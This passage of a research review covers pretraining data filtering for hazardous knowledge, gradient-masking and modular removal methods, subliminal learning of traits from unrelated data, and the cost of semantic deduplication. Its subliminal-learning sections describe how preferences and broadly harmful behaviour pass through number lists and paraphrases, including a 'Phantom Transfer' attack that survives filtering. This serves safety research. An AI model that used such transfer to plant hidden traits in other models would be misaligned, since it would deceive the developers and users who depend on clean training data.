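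However, Rathi and Radford acknowledge that measuring how well a model predicts medical tokens favours a method that stops it from learning to predict them. The two methods were closer on multiple-choice questions. Both reduced models to about chance on two medical exams, although token filtering lowered scores further on one of them. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in more distant subjects.

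### When the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's first published filtering experiment shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training on its output. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

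The researchers removed the documents that the small model flagged and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy on questions related to such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, with no significant loss on the tests of harmless abilities. They then added the better-scoring classifier as a second step, but this filter slightly raised the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest this may have happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which they had compared the classifiers.

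Rathi and Radford studied errors more systematically by flipping some of their token classifier's labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping 5% of its decisions would raise that to about 15%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. Small increases in error weakened the filter a great deal when the error rate was low, but less when it was already high. Random flipping also deletes harmless text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of material the filter misses.

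A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it misses less hazardous text, though it will also remove more harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters made the models worse at everything, but with enough scale they gave a better tradeoff between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, since a large model could still learn the other subjects from the remaining text.

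None of these experiments shows how many missed documents would restore a dangerous ability. The question was still open in November 2026, when *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with training that pushes a model away from the unwanted subject. The paper notes that documents the classifier misses stay in the ordinary pretraining data, and that its experiments did not vary the classifier's quality. The experiments also used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, in models of up to about a billion parameters.

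### Storing a subject in removable parameters

Another approach accepts that some documents will get through and tries to control where the model stores what it learns from them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. (Igor Shilov also led the canary experiments on near copies.) They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treat training text in three ways:

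- Text labelled as being on the subject updates only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text, which may include missed documents, updates everything.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved parameters to zero. They tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and deliberately left part of the Spanish unlabelled. For comparison, they trained models on data with only the labelled Spanish filtered out. These models quickly became better at Spanish when even a small share of it was left in, while models trained with gradient masking improved much more slowly.

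To put a number on this, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. They could then convert any model's loss on Spanish into the number of Spanish tokens that would have produced it, much as the canary experiments converted memorization into a number of exact copies:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / missed Spanish tokens

For a model with 64 million parameters and 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the result was

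965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

An ordinary filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. The stories contained about 720 million Spanish tokens. To do as well as gradient masking did when a fifth of those tokens were unlabelled, a filter could miss only 965,000 of them, a recall of almost 99.9%.

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. One explanation is that once the labelled Spanish has trained the reserved parameters, new Spanish text produces much larger gradients in them than English text does, even if it is unlabelled. Most of what the model learns from an unlabelled Spanish story therefore goes into the parameters that the researchers later switch off.

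This test is limited as evidence about paraphrases because the missed stories were a random sample and so resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier misses documents because they differ from those it was trained on. It might catch every research paper and miss every translation or casual forum post. Whether the missed documents would still update the reserved parameters depends on how closely their gradients align with those of the labelled papers.

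A second experiment used more natural errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own classification of its articles. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The strictly filtered model learned less biology than the weakly filtered one, which had evidently learned some from the neighbouring articles. The model trained with gradient masking retained even less, although it had trained on all of those articles. Gradient masking also slowed the learning of everything else, which was equivalent to wasting 5% to 6% of the computation.

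The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how much text restores a missing subject. The weakly filtered model matched the unfiltered one on biology after further training on 85 million tokens of biology text, compared with only about 137 million in the original data. A small amount of biology text that the filter missed would therefore have restored only part of the knowledge in this case. However, loss on encyclopedia articles is a poor measure of a specific dangerous skill that a few pages might teach.

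Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each dangerous subject, so a developer can delete the virology module from a public model and keep it for a vetted laboratory. When all the data had labels, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, GRAM removed the subject much more thoroughly than filtering did. Here too they appear to have chosen that half at random, and they list non-random labeling errors as a question for future research.

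### Do larger models need better filters?

Roland and colleagues found that both GRAM and ordinary filtering had a greater effect in larger models, testing sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The compute slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured also grew with model size. This is surprising, because larger models usually learn more from each example and should need less of the text that a filter misses to pick up a subject.

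Part of the answer is that both studies compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The unfiltered model improves rapidly at the unwanted subject as it grows, so the gap widens even if the filtered model improves too. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more for misuse, because a large filtered model could know enough to help an attacker while remaining far behind its unfiltered counterpart.

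The amount of missed text also grows with the corpus. If 0.1% of a 40-trillion-token corpus is about a dangerous subject and a filter finds 98% of it, the filter misses 800 million tokens. That is more than twice as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their further-training tests, although the missed tokens would be scattered through the corpus rather than concentrated at the end. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of harmful examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents work the same way, a filter with a fixed recall will become less adequate as datasets grow.

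Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to the largest size they tried. They think this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter misses or from examples in its prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Facts inferred from harmless documents

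Some facts can survive even if a filter catches every document on the subject. In *Connecting the Dots*, a model identified Paris from its distances to other cities, even though those cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away and the distances included added noise. The model had trained on about 5,000 documents for each of five hidden cities. It also answered questions about a city's country or typical food correctly more often than chance.

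A topic filter for Paris would have found nothing to delete. A stricter classifier would not help either, because each document is harmless by itself. To hide the city, a developer would have to remove a large share of the distances, along with any useful geography the model could have learned from them.

The models made similar inferences in other tasks. Models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on input-output pairs could write the underlying function. Putting up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them worked much less well, and essentially failed in the city task. The models therefore probably inferred the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and working out the city when asked.

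Inference was easier in these tasks than it would be from a pretraining corpus, where evidence about a laboratory technique would be more varied and mixed with everything else on the web. Even so, the models were unreliable and failed on some functions. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the two were compared, and both are now several generations old.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies another kind of inference, in which models use facts from earlier training data to explain examples they see later. It also discusses research in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned from examples alone. A filter that checks one document at a time cannot detect such combinations of facts and examples, which may even enter the data in different phases of training.

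Rathi and Radford raise a related problem with topic classifiers. Their classifier identifies tokens that contain medical knowledge, but they want to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine, which may include text with no obvious medical knowledge. Like Chen and colleagues, they suggest selecting documents by their estimated influence on a dangerous ability. This might catch some text that a topic filter misses, but it would help less in the Paris case, where each of thousands of documents contributes a little. Kim and colleagues found that gradients respond strongly to a text's format, so the selection could also be misleading.

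A model that lacks a piece of knowledge may have to work it out step by step before using it. Rathi and Radford argue that this written reasoning would give monitoring software more chances to notice a dangerous request. The argument holds for inferences a model makes when a user asks, but not for those it already made during training without writing them out.

### How developers describe their filters

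Developers of commercial models seem to filter this way commonly, but they publish few details. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories use at least basic data filtering for safety. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several developers' public statements and found that none explained precisely what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked the result.

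The model card for OpenAI's 2025 open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download, describes filtering harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing their pretraining methods for competitive and copyright reasons.

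Anthropic has disclosed more about its experiments than about its products' training data. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, its 2026 summary of the GRAM research, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered dataset produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. The company had not used GRAM in any production model and was unsure whether it ever would. It also warned that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. In a July 2026 statement on open-weights models, Anthropic's chief executive listed modular training among methods that might make such models safer and called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release.

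Tests on the finished model are useful to outsiders because they do not require knowing the filter's recall. They would also catch knowledge that the model inferred or learned from documents the filter missed, if the testers ask the right questions. They are especially important for open-weights models because a developer cannot withdraw the parameters later. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for these models, although users can still train them on the missing material or put it in a prompt. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to stop working as models become more capable.

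## Traits passed on by data with no shared meaning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from text whose meaning is unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers from another model that has it. By contrast, when a model worked out that a hidden city was Paris, the distances it had trained on were facts about Paris. Subliminal learning is the extreme case for any method that compares content. If the trait is a fondness for owls, no similarity threshold would match the lists of numbers with it, and a topic filter would find no topic to remove.

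### From teacher to student

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

1. **Teacher.** The researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. It tells the model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. **Data.** They ask this teacher to continue short lists of random three-digit numbers, until they have 10,000 usable answers.
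3. **Filter.** They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. **Student.** They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. Then they ask it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Code and worked solutions to mathematics problems also passed on traits. So did number lists from teachers with broadly harmful behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

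Researchers usually train a second student on numbers from a teacher without the trait, to check whether training on any numbers would change a model's favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also tried teachers and students built on different base models and found no reliable transfer. This control is more revealing, because if the numbers contained some obscure reference to owls, a different model should have been able to learn from it too.

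The effect varies a lot between models, even when the teacher and student share the same base model. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested five open models with several animals each. Training on the number lists raised the average probability of the teacher's animal by 9.1 points in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, by 0.8 points in a Llama model of similar size, and not at all in the smallest Qwen model.

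### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the base model. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose that teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀, and that acquiring the trait has moved the teacher a short distance d, to θ₀ + d. Let A be the matrix that gives how much each of the model's outputs on some input changes when each parameter changes slightly. On that input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about A d. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

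η Aᵀ A d

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this change with the teacher's own change is

d · (η Aᵀ A d) = η ‖A d‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless the trait left the teacher's outputs on that input unchanged. The input can be anything, including a list of numbers.

When the student and teacher share a base model, imitating the teacher's numbers and learning the trait directly can push the student's parameters in similar directions. Gradient alignment also lets a paraphrase stand in for its original, but here the texts share no meaning. If the student has a different base model, its outputs depend on its parameters differently. The inner product of the two directions can then be positive or negative, so there is no reason to expect the student to move towards the teacher.

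The original theorem covers one sufficiently small training step on any output of a teacher with the same base parameters, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps keep the same direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that gradient alignment in a small network that recognises handwritten digits stayed weakly positive throughout training and contributed to the transfer.

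The theorem also does not establish that the student moves far enough to show the trait. It does not strictly apply to the cat experiment, because the teacher there has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its system prompt.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers this case. They averaged the system prompt's effect on the teacher's internal activity and found that it was close to a single fixed vector. Adding this vector to a model without the prompt largely reproduced the trait. Fine-tuning on the numbers gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the student's change in that direction removed over half of the trait-related behaviour. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

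The explanation also predicts when traits fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not change the model's favourite animal, and students trained on numbers did not acquire these preferences either. The explanation shows why the base model matters too, since different models represent the same concept with different vectors. Blank and colleagues found that adding a model's own vector made that model better at predicting its own trait-influenced numbers, but adding OLMo's vector to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's.

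### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The rank r is the width of these thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, an adapter of rank 1 has 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million for full fine-tuning.

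Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate values. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the share of the student's answers naming wolves was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and the researchers concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA. Blank and colleagues had also seen it only under low-rank training. If this held generally, developers who train all of a model's parameters would face little risk from it.

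In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although lower-rank adapters need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

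Full fine-tuning had needed more data. With 500,000 different lists, the fully fine-tuned student acquired the preference strongly, as did students at every rank tested. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was a poor substitute. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable parameters and few examples can memorize the lists, while one with a small adapter or a great many examples has to learn what the lists have in common. Penalties that kept the student's weights small also strengthened the transfer, which fits this explanation.

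They reported each student's results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, and excluded students that no longer wrote coherent text. The figures therefore show what can happen rather than what a typical developer would see. They are still enough to refute the claim that the effect depends on LoRA, and other experiments also found it without LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed the effect under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), models trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats generated more images of cats, even with full fine-tuning.

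The reply does not refute Nief and colleagues' finding that their students mostly showed the trait only when the system prompt was the same in training and testing. The rank-32 student that named wolves in 50% of its answers did so in only 13% when the researchers left out Qwen's default prompt. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Feng and colleagues kept the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results do not show how widely the trait would appear in ordinary use.

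### Teachers and students from different models

Tang and colleagues tested the role of the base model more thoroughly than the original experiments had. They used small models with public pretraining histories. Some of these models started from the same random weights but received their training data in a different order. For each combination of models, they ran many fine-tuning experiments and counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

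| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different random start and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
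| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Only the two same-model rows meet the theorem's condition, because models that begin pretraining alike have drifted apart by the time fine-tuning starts. Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it does not require shared weights, but they clearly help. The medians for different models would be even lower if they included the students that did not beat every control. Among the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general language ability.

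Shared weights seem to matter less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as in some methods for training one model on another. A preference for bears passed this way from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these probabilities include those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation in a related experiment, transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished between two Pythia models of different sizes. Much of the signal therefore came from the probabilities for animal names, even though the training text never mentioned animals.

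### Shuffling and rewording the data

A developer might try to remove a trait that depends on the data's exact form by rewriting all the data. For numbers, the nearest equivalent is to change their order. In earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers among a teacher's answers removed most of the effect. Tang and colleagues went further and replaced every number with a random draw, preserving only how often each number had come first in the teacher's answers. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In the Pythia models, much of the trait was in the frequencies of numbers across the whole dataset, so comparing documents one at a time would reveal nothing unusual.

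Gisler and colleagues had a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for one animal faithfully paraphrase 1,000 statements unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for preserving meaning, then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of them. Compared with students of a neutral paraphraser, students of the one that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often, and students of the one that preferred eagles chose eagles 11 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

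The content made little difference. When the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, its students still chose dolphins 18 points more often. Rewording by the teacher therefore does not remove the trait and can introduce it. A developer who has a model rewrite web pages for training might add the model's preferences to text that didn't contain them.

The more useful test for removal is whether a different model can clean the data by paraphrasing it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survives even when another model paraphrases every sample. The teacher answers ordinary requests instead of listing numbers, and a filter removes every reference to what the teacher prefers. However, Feng and colleagues cite follow-up research which found that people and language models can often recognise the preference from subtle traces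 in the answers. A good paraphrase would keep these traces, so the attack probably depends on meaning that the filter leaves behind.

Yanagisawa and colleagues also paraphrased the questions but kept the teacher's answers, and the trait still transferred in many cases. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, strongest early in training, worked better. It reduced the average rise from 3.0 points to 0.2 in the number experiments. This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that penalties strengthen transfer, but most of the penalties they tried acted on the size of the weight changes, not on the predictions. The method failed in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, so it may not be reliable.

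Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the parameters instead. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for a change that appears in all the resulting models. This recovered the animal preferences without the researchers specifying what to look for. The method requires several datasets known to come from the same teacher, which a developer may have for its own synthetic data but not for web pages.

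### Human text and model-written text on the web

People wrote much of the web, and the theorem does not apply to their writing because they share no parameters with a language model. The models that have written web pages also almost never share the random weights from which a new model starts pretraining. These experiments give no evidence that a deleted page about Marchetti would survive in unrelated human writing. In ordinary web data, the deleted fact is much more likely to leak through paraphrases, translations and documents that imply it.

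Model-written pages are harder to judge. Traits usually transfer weakly between different models. The students in the number experiments also trained only on one teacher's output, whereas the web mixes text from many models with human writing. But pretraining adjusts every parameter on a very large amount of mostly unrepeated text, and Feng and colleagues found that unrepeated data strengthened the effect. Nobody in this research tested a small share of biased text in a full pretraining run.

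The risk is greatest when developers fine-tune a model on the output of another model that started from the same weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model on records that include the Marchetti sentence, then uses the fine-tuned model to write programming exercises. Later it deletes the sentence and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the other records and the exercises. No exercise mentions Marchetti, but the model that wrote them was trained on the sentence. By the theorem, training on the exercises could move the new model slightly towards the old one.

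These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, which can affect a wide range of answers. The location of the glassblower's workshop should hardly change how a model writes code, so the exercises would probably carry very little information about it. A general disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users, seems more likely to be passed on.

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Developers who already store the source page of every synthetic document would only need to record the model as well.

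## What stricter similarity thresholds catch and cost

Lowering the similarity threshold makes a filter stricter. It catches more paraphrases and translations but also deletes more harmless text, which may make the trained model worse. Comparing meanings instead of strings can improve this trade-off but takes more computation. Researchers have seldom measured all these effects for the same method, so the evidence comes from quite different settings.

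### Copied news stories

Researchers can measure how many variants a method misses only if they know every variant in the collection. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) built such a collection from old American newspapers. Local papers printed the same wire stories at about the same time, often after shortening or editing them, and the software that read the scanned pages added errors. Research assistants could therefore go through all the front-page articles from one day and group those from the same original. The test set had 14,211 articles from 1930 and 1974.

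The copies' similarity was far below the usual thresholds. On average, two copies had a Jaccard similarity of 0.30 on 3-grams and 0.23 on 5-grams, and 19% of pairs shared no 10-grams. A MinHash search set to find pairs above 0.75 would almost never flag an average pair.

Silcock and colleagues tuned each method on articles from a day in 1955, then compared its groups with the human ones using the adjusted Rand index. The index is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random grouping. MinHash scored 73.7, and a full comparison of n-grams scored 75.0. An embedding model trained on examples of copied articles scored 91.5. Adding a second model, which processed the two articles in each of the most promising pairs together, raised the score to 93.7.

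Embeddings did better only because of this training. A standard sentence-embedding model scored 70, slightly below MinHash. It was trained to recognize similar meaning, but Silcock and colleagues counted two reporters' accounts of the same event as different articles. Someone who wants a model to forget the event would need to remove both. The score of 91.5 therefore shows that a trained model can recognize shortened and garbled copies, not that it can find every text with the same content.

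MinHash can also catch such copies if the developer loosens its settings enough. Silcock and colleagues used 15 bands of 2 hashes in a larger test on 10 million articles. By the usual formula, this setting flags 76% of pairs with a similarity of 0.30, but also 3.7% of pairs with a similarity of 0.05. Nearly all pairs are unrelated, so even a small error rate produces many false matches. MinHash put an average of 11.6 articles in each group, compared with 6.4 for the embedding model and 6.3 in the hand-labelled data. The researchers think false matches probably inflated the MinHash groups.

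The same settings worked even less well on web news from C4, where MinHash flagged 40 times as many pairs as the embedding model. After the researchers switched MinHash to 10-grams and a threshold of 0.8, it found 82,000 articles with copies, while the embedding model found 902,000 without retuning. The researchers also checked a sample of the groups that only one method had found. In that sample, 44% of the MinHash groups were wrong, compared with 20% of the embedding model's groups. Many of the embedding model's errors were updated versions of a story.

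Changing how the software measures similarity can improve both recall and precision, whereas moving the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other. The difference between the embedding model and MinHash was largest for ReCoRD, a reading test based on news articles. In the web news, the embedding model found near copies of 519 of ReCoRD's 7,132 texts, and MinHash found near copies of two.

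### When true variants are rare

Even an accurate method can produce mostly wrong flags if there are few variants to find. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that each question in MBPP, the set of Python exercises, had about 4 semantic duplicates per 10,000 training texts. The newspaper test set had about 5 duplicates per 10,000 pairs.

Suppose that a language model judges 10,000 training texts against one test question. It recognizes 96% of the 4 true duplicates and wrongly accepts 5.5% of the other 9,996 texts, the highest error rate that Spiesberger and colleagues found in their hand-labelled sample. It then flags 3.8 duplicates and 550 other texts, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. In general, if π is the share of texts that are true variants, r is the recall and f is the share of other texts that the judge wrongly flags,

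precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The 5.5% comes from pairs that an embedding search had selected as similar, which are the hardest to judge. The judge would make far fewer mistakes on random web pages, most of which have nothing to do with Python, so the example is only illustrative. Still, for even half of its flags to be right, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one unrelated text in 2,600.

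Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models to do the judge's task. The model for MBPP had a precision of 97.7% on its validation set, where a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. It wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 non-duplicate pairs, or 0.7%. If only 4 in 10,000 texts were duplicates, the same error rate would give a precision of about 5%.

A two-stage search greatly improves the result. An embedding search first selects the closest 0.1% of texts, or 10 out of 10,000, and the judge then checks those. In the MBPP search, about 40% of the texts this close were duplicates, so the judge would check about 4 duplicates and 6 other texts.

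| Method | Texts judged | Duplicates flagged | Other texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 10,000 | 3.8 | 550 | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuned classifier reads everything | 10,000 | 3.6 | 71 | 5% |
| Judge reads the closest 0.1% | 10 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 92% |

The last row assumes that every duplicate is among the closest 0.1%, because that is where Spiesberger and colleagues looked. If the embedding search had missed half the duplicates, precision would still look excellent. A developer who checks only the flagged texts will not notice the missed duplicates. To estimate recall, the developer could plant known paraphrases and translations in the data and count how many the search finds.

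The closest 0.1% of a full corpus is also a lot of text. With a billion documents, the judge would have to read a million for each test question.

### How much computation it takes

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 GB of text in about two days on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. That is about 384 GPU-hours, or 1.5 per gigabyte. At the same rate, 100 TB would take about 150,000 GPU-hours. By comparison, Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 H100 hours in total to train the more than 70 models in their FineWeb experiments.

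Whether this is affordable depends on the model that the developer plans to train. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. For an embedding model with n parameters and one training pass by a model with N parameters,

embedding cost / training cost ≈ 2n / 6N = n / 3N

The embedding model in the MBPP search had 8 billion parameters. Using it on the whole corpus would add a third to the compute needed to train a model of the same size, but less than 1% for a model with 400 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues embedded text with a model of only 125 million parameters, which would add about 0.5% even when training the 8-billion-parameter model. Developers of the largest models can therefore embed their training data with little extra compute.

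Abbas and colleagues report that running SemDeDup took about 1% as much compute as training an image model that went through its data 32 times. It took about 29% as much compute as a single pass, which is closer to how developers pretrain language models.

Comparing embeddings can take far more computation than producing them. Silcock and colleagues needed about three hours on one GPU to compare 10 million articles with each other. Their collection was 19 GB. A 100 TB corpus is about 5,300 times as large, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the size, so comparing every pair would take about 85 million GPU-hours. SemDeDup avoids this by clustering the embeddings, which reduced the number of comparisons for 440 million images from 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹². For a fixed list of test questions or deletion requests, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the size of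 the corpus.

String methods usually take less computing time than embedding methods. MinHash took 3 hours and 40 minutes on the 19 GB of newspapers, mostly on an ordinary 32-core processor, while the whole embedding method took 11 hours and 45 minutes on a GPU. Suffix arrays need storage more than processing power. The index that Yoneda and colleagues built for soft pattern search takes up 21.6 TB for 1.4 trillion tokens, even after compression. Once the index is built, 95% of exact searches take at most 0.34 milliseconds and 95% of soft searches take at most 278 milliseconds. At 278 milliseconds each, soft searches for 100,000 sentences from deletion requests would take about eight hours.

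Very small embedding models are another option. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SemHash, a program that processed 1.8 million Wikipedia records in 83 seconds without a GPU. The survey does not report how many paraphrases such a small model misses.

Fast methods are most useful as a first stage. If one passes on only 1% of a 100 TB corpus, the large embedding model needs about 1,500 GPU-hours instead of 150,000. MinHash is a poor choice for this because it discards the paraphrases the second stage is supposed to find. A search for "Marchetti" would work better for the glassblower. It is fast and passes on the original, the paraphrase and the Italian translation, though not the sentence that places the Café Lenz in Trieste. Any variant the first stage misses stays in the corpus. If the first stage finds 90% of the variants and the second recognizes 96% of those, the developer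 removes only 86%.

### Models trained on less data

Abbas and colleagues tested a range of thresholds by removing more and more of LAION, a collection of web images with captions, and training an image-recognition model on the rest. The table gives the model's accuracy on ImageNet, an object-recognition test.

| Similarity threshold | Data kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 100% | 68.7% |
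| 0.93 | 63% | 68.7% |
| 0.876 | 50% | 68.3% |
| 0.835 | 40% | 66.9% |

Removing over a third of the images did not measurably lower accuracy on this test, but going from keeping 50% of them to keeping 40% lowered it by more than a point. Some of the loss may come from shorter training, since each model made the same number of passes through its data and smaller datasets meant fewer steps. With half the images but three-quarters of the original number of steps, accuracy rose to 69.2%, higher than with all the data.

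The results also varied widely by subject. With 63% of the images, accuracy fell by 6.4 points on a test of satellite and aerial photographs and rose by 15.3 points on handwritten digits. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could miss a serious drop on a specialized subject.

The benefits were smaller for text. Abbas and colleagues trained small language models on C4, whose makers had already removed repeated three-sentence passages. When the models saw the data only once, removing more of it made them worse at predicting new text, though random removal did more harm. Models trained after SemDeDup removed 20% of the documents could match those trained after a MinHash-based method removed 4%. Models that repeated the smaller datasets needed up to 10% to 15% less computation to match the performance of models trained on the full dataset.

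A threshold that works on a small sample may remove too much from a full corpus. Kazdan and colleagues found that the share of documents with a neighbour above any fixed similarity grew with the size of the sample. Abbas and colleagues largely avoid this problem by tuning the threshold on a tenth of the clusters rather than a tenth of the documents, which keeps most sampled documents with their near neighbours.

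Penedo and colleagues found that removing more text can also make a dataset worse. They began with 36 trillion tokens from 96 web snapshots and applied the same MinHash settings in two ways. Removing near copies within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens, and removing them across all snapshots left 4 trillion. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version. Compared with no deduplication, deduplicating within snapshots clearly improved test scores, but deduplicating across snapshots barely improved them.

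Penedo and colleagues examined a web snapshot from 2013. Deduplication across snapshots had removed 90% of it, because newer snapshots contained the same pages. They trained one model on the remaining 10% and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining 10% had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Good pages often stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots, while much of the junk appears only once. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that reducing small groups to one copy can do harm.

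Their experiments may understate the harm from leaving copies in. They simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. A random training sample of 350 billion tokens would include each document fewer than twice on average, but training on everything would include it 100 times.

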